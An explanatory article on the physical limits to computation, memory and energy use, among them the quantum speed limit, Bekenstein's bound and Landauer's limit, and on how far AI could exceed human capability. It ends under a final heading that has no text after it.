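# Physical limits on optimising agents, and how far finite intelligences could exceed humans

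## The difference between being finite and being small

Physical limits on optimising agents are the bounds that the laws of nature and mathematics set on any system that pursues goals, including animals, people, companies and machines. Many of the central results are decades old. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived the minimum energy needed to erase information in 1961, and Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981 that a region of space with a given energy can hold only a limited amount of information. The main dispute is whether these limits are close enough to human ability to stop artificial intelligence (AI) from greatly surpassing people, or so far above it that they hardly matter.

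### What an agent needs

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. A thermostat, which reads the temperature and switches a boiler on or off, is about the simplest example. An optimiser is any agent or process that makes outcomes ranking high by some goal more likely than they would otherwise be. Natural selection is an optimiser but not an agent, because it doesn't observe its surroundings.

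*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) describes an agent as a physical system that can observe, intervene and store internal states. Such a system is part of the universe, so its memory, its rate of computing and the channel connecting it to its environment are finite. It cannot hold a complete copy of the world and has to work from a simplified model. Li builds a much more speculative theory of meaning on this starting point, but the starting point does not depend on that theory.

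Most of what an agent relies on is computation, memory, energy, information, time or matter, and each of these has known limits. Most of the examples below come from a longer list in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind on how AI might develop after it reaches human level.

| Resource | What an agent does with it | Example of a limit |
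|---|---|---|
| Computation | Works out consequences and compares plans | Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation |
| Memory | Keeps what it has learned | Bekenstein's bound on the information in a finite space with finite energy |
| Energy | Runs its computations and moves things | Landauer's limit, the least heat released when one bit is erased |
| Information | Tells which situation it is in | The finite precision of every measurement |
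| Time | Waits for signals and for experiments to finish | The speed of light |
| Matter | Builds tools, sensors and copies of itself | Some arrangements of matter are impossible in a given space with given energy |

An agent can often make up for a shortage of one resource by using more of another. A chess program may look up an endgame in a stored table instead of calculating it, which uses more memory but less computation. This has limits, since no amount of calculation can recover a fact about the world that left no trace in anything the agent observed.

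### A limit can exist and be far away

A person walks at about 1.4 metres per second. Nothing travels faster than light, which moves at about 300 million metres per second, so the limit on how fast people can move is some 200 million times walking pace. An airliner at 250 metres per second is about 180 times faster than a walker and still more than a million times slower than light. Someone who knew only that a maximum speed exists would have had no reason to doubt that airliners were possible.

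The speed of light seriously constrains other tasks. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth steering a lunar rover sees the result of each command at least 2.6 seconds after giving it, and better engineering will not shorten that delay. Whether the limit matters depends on how long the delay is compared with how quickly the task needs a response, so knowing that the speed of light is finite is not enough to tell.

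No mind can be infinitely capable, but it does not follow that minds level off near the human range. That conclusion needs a further, quantitative premise about where the limits lie. People also often wrongly infer that a machine could do anything because the physical limits are enormously high. Genewein and colleagues hold that even a system far beyond human level would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. They add that their list of limits does not easily yield predictions about particular feats, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain.

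It helps to distinguish the ceiling, the headroom and the binding limit. The ceiling is the best performance on a task that any physically possible agent could reach. The headroom is the distance between human performance and that ceiling. The binding limit is the one a given agent would meet first, and it determines what that agent can do even if its other resources would allow more.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), rests in part on a "no human ceiling" assumption, which holds that AI progress on a task will not stop once a system matches the most capable human. The plan cites tasks where AI has already surpassed human ability, expects more of them, and finds no principled argument that progress would stop at parity. These reasons bear on whether humans are at the ceiling, a question easily confused with how high the ceiling is or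 what would stop progress first. The assumption could be true without answering either of those.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, takes up what would halt it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies AI systems that help to build their successors, and he lists several ceilings at which such a process might stop:

- Intelligence itself has limits, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge.
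- The resources within reach are limited. The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible algorithm.
- Training data may lack the information that some skills require.
- Defects in the starting system may stall the climb before any of these come into play.

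Ord complains that discussions of self-improving AI sometimes assume that only the limits of intelligence itself could end the process, and then treat the result as a perfect reasoner. Even if those limits are very high, the process could stop well below them. If a lower limit holds it back today, somebody may be able to lift that limit. For example, a weather office with a computer a thousand times faster but no new satellites or ground stations will soon be limited by its observations, but it can then buy more stations.

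### Two ways for headroom to be small

On some tasks nobody, however intelligent, could do much better than people already do. There are two quite different reasons for this.

Tic-tac-toe has only 765 distinct positions, counting rotations and reflections as the same, and a short list of rules (complete a line if possible, otherwise block one, otherwise make or block a double threat, and so on) is enough never to lose. Two players who follow the rules always draw. Many children work this out for themselves. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), estimates that a digital mind on existing hardware could think at least 10,000 times faster than a human. Even if that is right, such a mind would still draw against a careful ten-year-old, because the game is too easy for the extra speed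 to help.

Day-by-day weather forecasts lose most of their value after roughly ten days to two weeks, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors in the measured starting state grow exponentially. *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* (2021) describes a machine-learning system that learned from past weather and produced very large numbers of forecasts for the same event. When predicting one- or two-week averages four to six weeks ahead, it did better than simply predicting the usual weather for the date, but its skill was still low. By several measures it came close to the physics-based forecasts of the major weather centres, whose skill at that range was also low. Two such different methods would be expected to perform similarly if the limit on predictability were low, but this isn't proof, since both could have lacked the same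 observations. The limit is also contested. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) argues for a horizon more than twice the traditional two weeks.

In symbols, if P* is the ceiling and P_h is human performance, headroom is

H = P* − P_h.

In tic-tac-toe, H is zero because P_h has reached a perfect score. In long-range forecasting, H may be small because P* is itself small. But weak human performance looks the same whether the ceiling is low or people are just bad at the task. For decades people failed to predict a protein's folded shape from its sequence, and then AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, did it well. So human failure alone is poor evidence of a low ceiling. We also need an independent reason to think the ceiling is low, such as a measured rate at which errors grow.

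Headroom also depends on how the task is stated. Predicting how much rain will fall in a particular valley on a given day six weeks ahead may be close to impossible for anyone. Farming the valley so that the crop survives most kinds of weather is a different task, with a different limit on performance.

### Measuring how far

The quantities in this subject range so widely that writers count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A thousandfold increase is 3 OOMs, and when factors multiply, their OOMs add. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives a typical calculation. If AI's share of the world's electricity rose 100-fold (2 OOMs) and solar power on Earth raised the total energy supply 3,000-fold (about 3.5 OOMs), AI would have 300,000 times as much energy. That is about 5.5 OOMs, which Forethought rounds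 to 5.

Those figures are orders of magnitude of a resource. Performance is harder to put on a scale, and Ord shows how much the choice of scale matters. Chess players have Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If the best program gains 50 points a year, it is correct to call its progress linear in Elo, and also correct to call it exponential in its odds against a fixed opponent, which grow by a third every year.

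Whether performance has an upper limit can depend on the scale used to measure it. A system that completes 99% of its tasks correctly can improve by only one percentage point. But the average number of tasks between failures can grow without limit, from 100 at 99% to 1,000 at 99.9%, 10,000 at 99.99%, and infinity at 100%. Ord uses a similar comparison to warn that a measure can go to infinity even if the system has only become fully reliable at one kind of work. "Far above human" therefore means little unless the task and scale are specified.

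### Above which humans?

The comparison also depends on which humans are meant. The mathematician I. J. Good, whom Ord quotes, compared a machine with one person at a time when he wrote in 1965 that it could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Genewein and colleagues use "AGI", artificial general intelligence, for a system at roughly the level of the median individual on most cognitive tasks. Their standard for "superintelligence" is much higher than Good's, because the system must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they suggest a machine that reliably does better than tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. Even with only ten thousand experts, the machine would have to outdo 100,000 years of expert work within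 a year.

The imagined experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010. The date is fixed because better tools make people more capable. Without it, the experts could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so nothing could ever count as exceeding them. The definition also excludes AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo, because each is superhuman in only one domain. It does not require the machine to be one mind, so millions of copies working in parallel would qualify. A system that is at expert level in every domain, but not above it, falls between the two terms.

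When work divides well among many people, a machine can surpass every individual human without surpassing human organisations. A machine that designs aircraft as well as a hundred of the best engineers together would surpass any engineer who ever lived, but a manufacturer with ten thousand engineers may still beat it. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes superintelligence of speed, collective organisation and quality. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, though he reserves even that term for systems much more powerful than present human groups.

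Adding people helps far less when the work can't be divided among them. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* argues that several reasonably good players sharing control of one army in the video game StarCraft will lose to a single very good player. Its classic example is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who voted on their moves over the internet. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. This is weak evidence, because it is only one game and voting is a crude way to pool judgement. Kasparov also wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. Still, the best group may be no better than its best member on tasks like this. Genewein and colleagues allow for that by using the best individual or a group of the ideal size, whichever does better, to represent human performance.

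How far machines could exceed humans also depends on which humans they are compared with. A lone person looking at the sky can forecast the weather perhaps a day ahead, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. A national weather service with satellites and supercomputers has already made much of that improvement. Machines might therefore be able to vastly exceed one person but not a civilisation, and people who speak of superintelligence usually mean vastly exceeding a civilisation.

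### Effective compute

Discussions of how fast AI is approaching any of these levels usually measure its inputs, since outputs are so hard to scale. The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers. Counting FLOPs misses improvements in software, because a better algorithm reaches the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this:

effective compute = computation × gain in algorithmic efficiency

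If a laboratory doubles its computation while better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given result to a third, its effective compute rises sixfold. Genewein and colleagues estimate the recent growth in effective compute by multiplying three yearly factors: about 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The last figure comes partly from image recognition, where researchers tracked how much computation it takes to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, or one order of magnitude a year. They stress that each factor is uncertain, and a more recent estimate of the algorithmic factor is 6.

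Ability need not grow at the same rate as effective compute. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capabilities rise in proportion to effective compute or whether each further step requires ten times as much as the last. Progress over a decade would be very different in the two cases. The algorithmic factor also depends on the task used to measure it, so a gain found in image recognition need not carry over to planning a business. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make present kinds of system excel at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and where no such check exists, performance may level off however much computation is available.

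## How fast matter can compute and how much it can store

Every step of a computation changes the machine's physical state, and each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states the machine must be able to take. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system with a given energy can change state, and thermodynamics limits how many states it has. Physicists can calculate both limits without knowing how future computers will work, and both are dozens of orders of magnitude above what any existing machine achieves.

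### The quantum speed limit

To flip a bit from 0 to 1, a computer has to reach a state that a measurement can tell apart from the old one with certainty. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that a system with average energy E cannot reach an orthogonal state in less time than

t = πħ/2E.

Here ħ is Planck's constant h divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E is the system's energy above the lowest it can have.

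The proof is short. A quantum state is in general a combination of components, each with a definite energy. Let p_n be the probability of finding the energy E_n, so that the average of the E_n is E. Each component behaves like a clock hand turning at the rate E_n/ħ. The overlap between the state at time t and the starting state is the average of all the hands:

S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−iE_n t/ħ).

At the start the hands all point the same way and S is 1. The state becomes orthogonal to the starting state when the hands cancel and S is 0. That requires the average of cos(E_n t/ħ) and the average of sin(E_n t/ħ) both to be zero. For every x ≥ 0, it is also true that

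cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

Setting x = E_n t/ħ and averaging over the components gives

average cosine ≥ 1 − (2/π)(Et/ħ + average sine).

When both averages are zero, this becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, which rearranges to t ≥ πħ/2E.

Some states reach the limit exactly. A system in an equal superposition of energy 0 and energy 2E has average energy E. The phase of the zero-energy part stays fixed while the phase of the other part rotates. After half a turn, which takes πħ/(2E), their contributions to the overlap with the starting state cancel, so the system is in a state fully distinguishable from the one it started in.

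An older theorem, by Mandelstam and Tamm, limits a machine's speed by the spread in its energy, rather than by the average as the 1998 theorem does. The older theorem alone left open the possibility that a machine with little average energy might be extremely fast, because its energy spread could still be enormous. The 1998 theorem ruled this out. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, combined the two bounds, which coincide when the spread equals the average.

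Because each operation takes a minimum time, a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule. This limit applies to a system flipping back and forth between two states. Margolus and Levitin found that a system passing through a long sequence of different states can perform only half as many, about 3 × 10^33.

The theorem concerns a single starting state, but a logic gate has to work on any input, so *How fast can a quantum gate be?* (2026) derives limits for whole gates. It finds the same minimum time for three standard gates, which act on one, two and three quantum bits (qubits), although the limit varies considerably among other gates. *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025) applies the theorem in reverse to an IBM quantum processor, inferring from its behaviour that one- and two-qubit gates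 need at least about 10^-27 joules. That is roughly the energy that typically drives such circuits, so existing hardware may already be close to the speed limit for the tiny energies it uses.

### A kilogram of computer

Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), applied the theorem to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the "ultimate laptop". He assumed that all of its mass is available as energy. By E = mc², that is 9.0 × 10^16 joules, so the machine can perform at most

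2mc²/πħ = 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

Lloyd put the computers of his day at about 10^10 operations a second, 40 orders of magnitude lower.

Hans-Joachim Bremermann had published a similar limit in 1962. His figure is mc²/h, or 1.36 × 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's. Bremermann was asking how much energy it takes to communicate a bit, and he started from Heisenberg's uncertainty relation between energy and time. Lloyd reports three objections to the derivation:

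- Critics held that it misreads the uncertainty relation. A common misreading takes the relation to set the time needed to measure an energy accurately. Correctly understood, it sets the time a state with a given energy spread needs to become distinguishable from what it was.
- It ignores degeneracy, the fact that several distinguishable states can have the same energy.
- It ignores nonlinear effects in communication.

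Bremermann's number is nevertheless close to the later one. This is less of a coincidence than it seems, because mc²/h is the only rate that can be formed by multiplying and dividing powers of a mass, the speed of light and Planck's constant. An argument from those three quantities can contain errors in its details and still give a result that is off by only a small factor.

### Can a computer evade the energy limit?

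Lloyd's calculation assumes that each operation takes the machine to a state fully distinguishable from, or orthogonal to, the last. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that a quantum computer need not work that way. In his design, a register counts the program's steps. The register starts as a broad wave spread over many counts, all of them blank steps before the program begins. The wave then moves until it lies entirely over blank steps after the program ends, by which time the machine has carried out all G gates. However large G is, the whole machine passes through only about three orthogonal states. The timing of each gate is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are correlated, so the gates still act in the right order.

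The ratio of speed to energy in this design grows in proportion to G, so energy alone doesn't limit the speed of computation. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, discusses this result alongside Lloyd's and accepts that a realistic bound needs further assumptions. The result doesn't show that unlimited speed is possible, and Jordan thinks it unlikely. If the forces between the qubits have a fixed strength, his machines use less energy per step but don't become arbitrarily fast. He leaves open whether they could survive noise.

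He also suggests a bound that doesn't rely on energy. Two qubits cannot interact faster than a signal can travel between them, so if there is a limit to how densely qubits can be packed, there is also a limit to how fast they can compute. Atoms in a solid are about 2 × 10^-10 metres apart, a distance light covers in about 7 × 10^-19 seconds. If each of the roughly 10^25 atoms in a kilogram held a qubit, together they could perform about 10^43 operations a second. So a computer built of atoms would still face a limit below Lloyd's even if someone found a way round the energy bound.

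### How entropy limits memory

A memory of m bits needs 2^m distinguishable states, so a system with N states can hold log₂ N bits. Entropy measures uncertainty about which state a system is in. It is greatest when every available state is equally likely, and that maximum, measured in bits, is also log₂ N. The maximum entropy of a piece of matter therefore gives its memory capacity. The designer of a working computer would have to control its state exactly rather than leave it random, and the maximum entropy is only a measure of how many states are available.

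Lloyd estimated the maximum by treating the litre as a box full of light with a total energy of mc². Packing that much energy into a litre gives a temperature of 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin. The entropy of radiation is 4E/3T, and dividing by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, converts it to

2.13 × 10^31 bits.

Other light particles would raise the capacity only a little. Even 10,000 times as many kinds would increase it only tenfold.

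### What the Bekenstein bound adds

Unlike Lloyd's estimate, Jacob Bekenstein's bound doesn't depend on knowing what could fill the box, because it comes from a thought experiment about black holes. Bekenstein describes it in *Black holes and information theory*. Someone drops a capsule of energy E and radius R into a large black hole as gently as possible. The capsule's entropy disappears from view, so if total entropy is never to fall, the black hole's entropy has to rise by at least as much.

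A black hole's entropy is proportional to the area A of its horizon, the surface from which nothing returns. Leaving out Boltzmann's constant, it equals Ac³/4Għ, where G is the gravitational constant. The gentlest possible drop enlarges the horizon by 8πGER/c⁴. Multiplying the two together gives the smallest rise in entropy, and the capsule cannot have held more than that:

S ≤ 2πRE/ħc.

Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits. For a one-kilogram computer in a one-litre sphere, the Bekenstein bound is about 10^42 bits, tens of billions of times Lloyd's estimate. The bound is therefore too loose to set the capacity of his computer, but it implies that no undiscovered kind of matter could raise that capacity above about 10^42 bits.

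The holographic bound depends only on surface area and allows about 10^69 bits per square metre, or a little under 10^68 bits for the same litre. *Limitations on quantum information from black hole physics* notes that the Bekenstein bound is tighter for everyday objects, where gravity is weak.

The gravitational constant G cancels in the derivation of the Bekenstein bound, and later work suggests that the bound doesn't depend on gravity. *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013) concludes that it follows from quantum mechanics and special relativity alone. Horacio Casini proved a precise version in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (2008). His version also answers a long-standing objection that more kinds of particle would allow more entropy for the same energy. An observer confined to a small region sees noise even in empty space, and adding kinds of particle makes a stored message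 harder to distinguish from that noise.

The bound's scope is less certain. *How does the entropy/information bound work?* excludes the insides of black holes and doesn't guarantee the bound for large pieces of the universe. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call it "folklore rather than established fact" that the bound is a general limit on stored information. In the communication system they studied, the bound held for bits and qubits. For zero-bits, a weaker quantum resource that can be used to check whether two states match, it held only when both the sender and the receiver had limited space and energy. This exception makes little difference for ordinary digital memory, which stores bits.

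### Why a fast computer has to work in parallel

The speed limit applies to the total number of operations, however the designer divides the energy. If N gates share the energy E equally, each has E/N and performs at most 2E/πħN operations a second. Together they perform

N × 2E/πħN = 2E/πħ,

the same as a single gate with all the energy. Ten times as many gates means that each one runs a tenth as fast.

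Which arrangement is better depends on the problem. A million gates can easily divide the work of searching a million documents for a word, but extra gates would sit idle in a calculation where each step needs the result of the one before.

The speed of light limits this choice. Light takes about 3.3 × 10^-10 seconds to cross a one-litre cube, which is 10 centimetres wide. Each bit in Lloyd's computer flips about every 4 × 10^-20 seconds, so it flips more than eight billion times before anything from the far side can affect it. The parts therefore have to work almost independently, on separate pieces of a problem or on pieces that rarely need to exchange results.

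This delay already matters to engineers. Light travels only 10 centimetres during one cycle of an ordinary processor running at three billion cycles a second, and signals in real wires are slower. Light takes a microsecond, or 3,000 cycles, to cross a data centre 300 metres wide. It would take about 0.04 seconds, or more than 100 million cycles, to cross a computer as wide as the Earth. Faster processors would not shorten these delays and would go through more cycles during each one.

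With its energy fixed, the memory of Lloyd's computer grows as the fourth root of its volume. If it filled 10,000 litres instead of one, it would have ten times the memory, but each bit would flip a tenth as often. Shrinking it would leave fewer bits, but they would flip faster and communicate over shorter distances.

The extreme case is a kilogram of matter compressed into a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, hundreds of billions of times smaller than a proton. Its energy stays the same, so the limit on how fast it can compute does too.

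| One kilogram as | One litre of radiation | A black hole |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 5.4 × 10^50 | 5.4 × 10^50 |
| Memory in bits | 2 × 10^31 | 4 × 10^16 |
| Time for a bit to flip | 4 × 10^-20 s | 7 × 10^-35 s |
| Time for a signal to cross | 3 × 10^-10 s | 2 × 10^-35 s |

A signal moving at the speed of light can travel around the black hole's horizon to the other side in less time than a bit takes to flip. Every bit can therefore in effect influence every other within a single operation, and the machine works serially. But it holds only about five petabytes, which ordinary disk drives can already store.

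A black hole computer would also evaporate almost at once. Lloyd estimates that it would last about 10^-19 seconds, long enough for 10^32 operations. A formula in Reilly and Lloyd (2025), *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, gives about 8 × 10^-17 seconds. The estimates differ because the lifetime depends on how many kinds of particle carry the energy away. The user would have to recover the answer from the radiation the hole gives off, if the information survives in it. Reilly and Lloyd find it hard to imagine, even in principle, how anyone could program such a machine or read its output. The computer would also have to make fewer than about one error in 10^15 operations, because it has nowhere to put the entropy that errors create.

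### Why the litre-sized machine is out of reach

Nobody is likely to build the litre-sized version either. Lloyd's figure requires all the computer's mass to become energy that performs logic, but in a real computer nearly all of that energy stays in the mass of its particles. A laptop battery holds about 2 × 10^5 joules, or two trillionths of the energy in a kilogram of matter. Releasing the rest of the kilogram's energy would be like exploding about 21 million tonnes of TNT.

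Ordinary chips also compute far more slowly than the quantum limit allows for the energy they use, because each gate moves millions of electrons. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a modern transistor dissipates about 10^-16 joules per operation. By the theorem, that much energy could flip a bit in under 2 × 10^-18 seconds, about 200 million times faster than one cycle of a three-gigahertz processor. Chips use many electrons per bit because this makes the bit stable and easy to control.

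At full capacity, Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would be a plasma at nearly 10^9 kelvin, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Its radiation pressure would be more than a thousand times the pressure at the centre of the Sun, and no material could contain it. Computing with it would also require setting and guiding its state exactly. Existing quantum computers run at low energies and temperatures to allow such control.

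The machine would also have to correct its errors. Correcting an error pushes entropy out of the computer and releases heat, all of which has to leave through the surface. Lloyd calculated that the machine would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even at that rate it would need about 4 × 10^26 watts flowing through it, roughly the power output of the Sun. He concluded that a real machine would have to run more slowly than the limit allows.

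### How to read a bound so far above practice

The performance of the best machine anyone could build lies somewhere between that of existing machines and the physical bound. When the two are 40 orders of magnitude apart, the bound gives almost no information about what the best machine could do, so the bound of 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second is not a forecast.

Lloyd narrowed the gap somewhat by estimating what a kilogram of ordinary matter could compute without exploding. It contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the bits flipped 10^15 times a second through the usual electrical forces between nuclei and electrons, the kilogram would perform about 10^40 operations a second. This is a rough estimate of what atoms could do, and no one has a design for such a machine. Getting data in and out would also be a serious problem. Reading just 10^23 bits one after another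 at 10^12 bits a second would take thousands of years.

Reilly and Lloyd estimate that all the world's electronic computers together perform about 10^21 operations a second. Even if the true total is a hundred times higher, the kilogram of ordinary matter would still outpace them by a factor of 10^17. Anyone who argues that physics will soon stop the growth of computing must therefore point to some lower limit, such as heat, manufacturing or cost.

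The number of operations a machine can perform is also a poor measure of its ability. On some problems, such as guessing an encryption key, each added bit doubles the work, so a machine 10^40 times faster could guess a key only about 133 bits longer in the same time.

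## How much energy a computation needs

The quantum speed limit depends on how much energy a machine contains, and the machine could in principle keep all of it. Electricity bills and cooling depend on how much energy turns into heat. Physics also sets a minimum for this heat, but only when a computation erases information.

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 without checking which it held. The cell's two possible states have become one. But under the laws of physics, different starting states of the world as a whole always lead to different final states. So the information about which value the cell held must still exist outside the cell, usually in the motion of nearby atoms.

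The cell's entropy has fallen by one bit, or k ln 2 in physical units, and the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Surroundings at temperature T gain that much entropy by absorbing heat of

Q = kT ln 2.

This is Landauer's limit. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, it equals 2.9 × 10^-21 joules (1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693), so a joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. Only an extremely slow erasure reaches the limit. A faster one gives off extra heat in inverse proportion to the time it takes.

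Physicists from Lyon, Augsburg and Kaiserslautern first measured the heat released by erasing a bit in 2012, using a microscopic bead that a laser held in one of two traps. As they slowed the erasure down, the average heat approached Landauer's limit. A more precise experiment in 2014 gave the same result. In 2016 another group flipped a tiny magnetic bit at 300 kelvin using about 4.2 × 10^-21 joules, 44% above the limit. Some philosophers, including John Norton, argue that the usual derivations of Landauer's principle are circular, but most physicists accept it.

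### From erasures to arithmetic

To compare Landauer's limit with real chips, we need to know how many bits a machine erases per FLOP. Forethought makes a rough estimate for 8-bit numbers. An operation takes in two numbers and returns one, so it discards 8 bits, and intermediate steps discard a few more. Forethought rounds the total to 10, which gives

3 × 10^20 ÷ 10 = 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule.

It put the chips of March 2025 at about 10^13 FLOP per joule, 6.5 OOMs lower.

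Newer chips hardly change this. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, gives specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin processors, which went into full production in 2026. The site can perform 7 × 10^20 8-bit operations a second, or 7 × 10^12 per joule. These are peak figures, and real programs achieve less. At peak, the gap is 6.6 OOMs.

The assumption of 10 erasures is much less certain than the starting figure, because it requires the machine to discard one of its inputs at every operation, which isn't logically necessary. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) uses the entropy of a model's input minus the entropy of its output to calculate the minimum energy needed to run the model. If a model only multiplies each input by a fixed number, the difference is close to zero, since dividing by that number recovers the input. Rounding can still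 lose some information, and models with many parameters lose more.

A neural network also reuses its weights, the stored numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. A layer that turns 1,000 8-bit numbers into 1,000 others has a million weights and performs about two million FLOP, but its input contains only 8,000 bits. A machine that erased the whole input would erase only 0.004 bits per FLOP, as long as it could undo its intermediate results instead of erasing them.

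Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, questions whether erasures per FLOP are the right thing to count. He describes a network as a set of elastic parts that settle into the answer when the input changes. If the input changes slowly enough, running the network takes no net work. At the fastest useful speed, it uses about kT of energy for each number in the widest layer, however many weights there are. Landauer's minimum energy arises because a digital bit needs two long-lived states, while this machine has only one stable state for each input. Tkachenko checked his bounds, which don't apply to digital chips, in simulations.

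*Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that a small network running on digital hardware uses about 5 × 10^12 kT to recognise one handwritten digit. The network performs 26,432 multiplications, each followed by an addition, so each pair uses about 200 million kT. The paper estimates that an analogue device driven by thermal noise could do the same task with about 10^5 kT, but nobody has built such a device.

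Ten erasures per FLOP is too few for ordinary digital circuits. Even a very simple multiplier switches dozens of transistors, and each one discards its stored energy, so the estimate of 3 × 10^19 is too high for chips like today's. Other kinds of machine could in principle exceed it.

### What present transistors could reach

Nearly all chips use CMOS, a technology that represents bits by electric charge and turns the energy of that charge into heat whenever a bit changes. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far it could improve. They considered 4-bit arithmetic, which needs less energy than higher precision, and counted three ways of losing energy:

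- **Switching.** A transistor needs an energy barrier to stop heat from flipping its bit at random. A barrier of kT ln 2 would fail constantly, and reliable operation probably needs 10 to 100 times more. They allowed 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch. A simple 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which roughly a tenth switch at any one time. Control circuits and other overheads could raise those 30 switches to 3,000.
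- **Wiring.** Every switch has to charge at least one wire.
- **Leakage.** Some current flows through transistors even when they are idle. In the early 2000s the industry expected leakage to become the largest loss, but fin-shaped transistors then cut it by orders of magnitude. Ho and his co-authors found it negligible unless the supply voltage is very low.

"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" estimates a typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per joule, uncertain by a factor of about five either way, based on random values drawn from the range for each input. It assumes that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so the limit at 16 bits is 2.9 × 10^14. NVIDIA's H100, a leading chip in 2023, reached 1.4 × 10^12 at 16 bits, about 207 times lower.

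A Rubin data centre is about 180 times below the limit at 16 bits and about 340 times below it at 4 bits. The gap is wider at 4 bits because Rubin's speed only doubles from 8 bits to 4, whereas the square rule predicts a fourfold gain. The figures at 8 bits compare as follows.

| | 8-bit FLOP per joule | Compared with Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin data centre, 2026 | 7 × 10^12 | 1 |
| Typical CMOS limit, from Ho and colleagues | 1.2 × 10^15 | 170 |
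| Landauer's limit, at 10 erasures per FLOP | 3 × 10^19 | 4 million |

CMOS could therefore improve by a little over 2 OOMs, and the other 4.4 OOMs would need a different technology.

### Why wires use so much energy

A chip sends a bit by charging a wire or draining it. Each charge and discharge turns into heat an energy of

E = CV²,

where V is the voltage and C the wire's capacitance, which measures how much charge it takes to raise the voltage. Capacitance grows with length, at about 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre. A wire one millimetre long at 0.7 volts therefore loses about 10^-13 joules each time, more than 30 million times Landauer's limit.

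Halving the width of a transistor cuts its energy use to about a quarter. Wires don't benefit as much, because a thinner wire has about the same capacitance per metre. Ho and colleagues found that this figure barely changed between 2007 and 2022. Chips with more transistors also needed more wire, and a modern chip contains kilometres of it. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that wires and repeaters, the gates that boost signals, used 30–60% of a chip's energy. Repeaters made up 50–80% of all the gates in fast chips.

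Moving data off the chip takes even more energy. Ho and colleagues list about 1.5 × 10^-13 joules for one 16-bit operation and 5 × 10^-12 joules for fetching a single bit from main memory. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as one operation on it, so designers try to use each number many times once it has arrived. The typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15 may be too high, because it counts mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit.

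Lower voltages would save energy, since the energy needed is proportional to the square of the voltage. Going from 0.7 volts to 0.1 would reduce it by a factor of 49. In theory transistors can work at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage they carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Correcting the resulting errors would probably take as much energy as the lower voltage saved, so Ho and colleagues took 0.1 volts as the lowest plausible value.

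### Limits that engineers can get round

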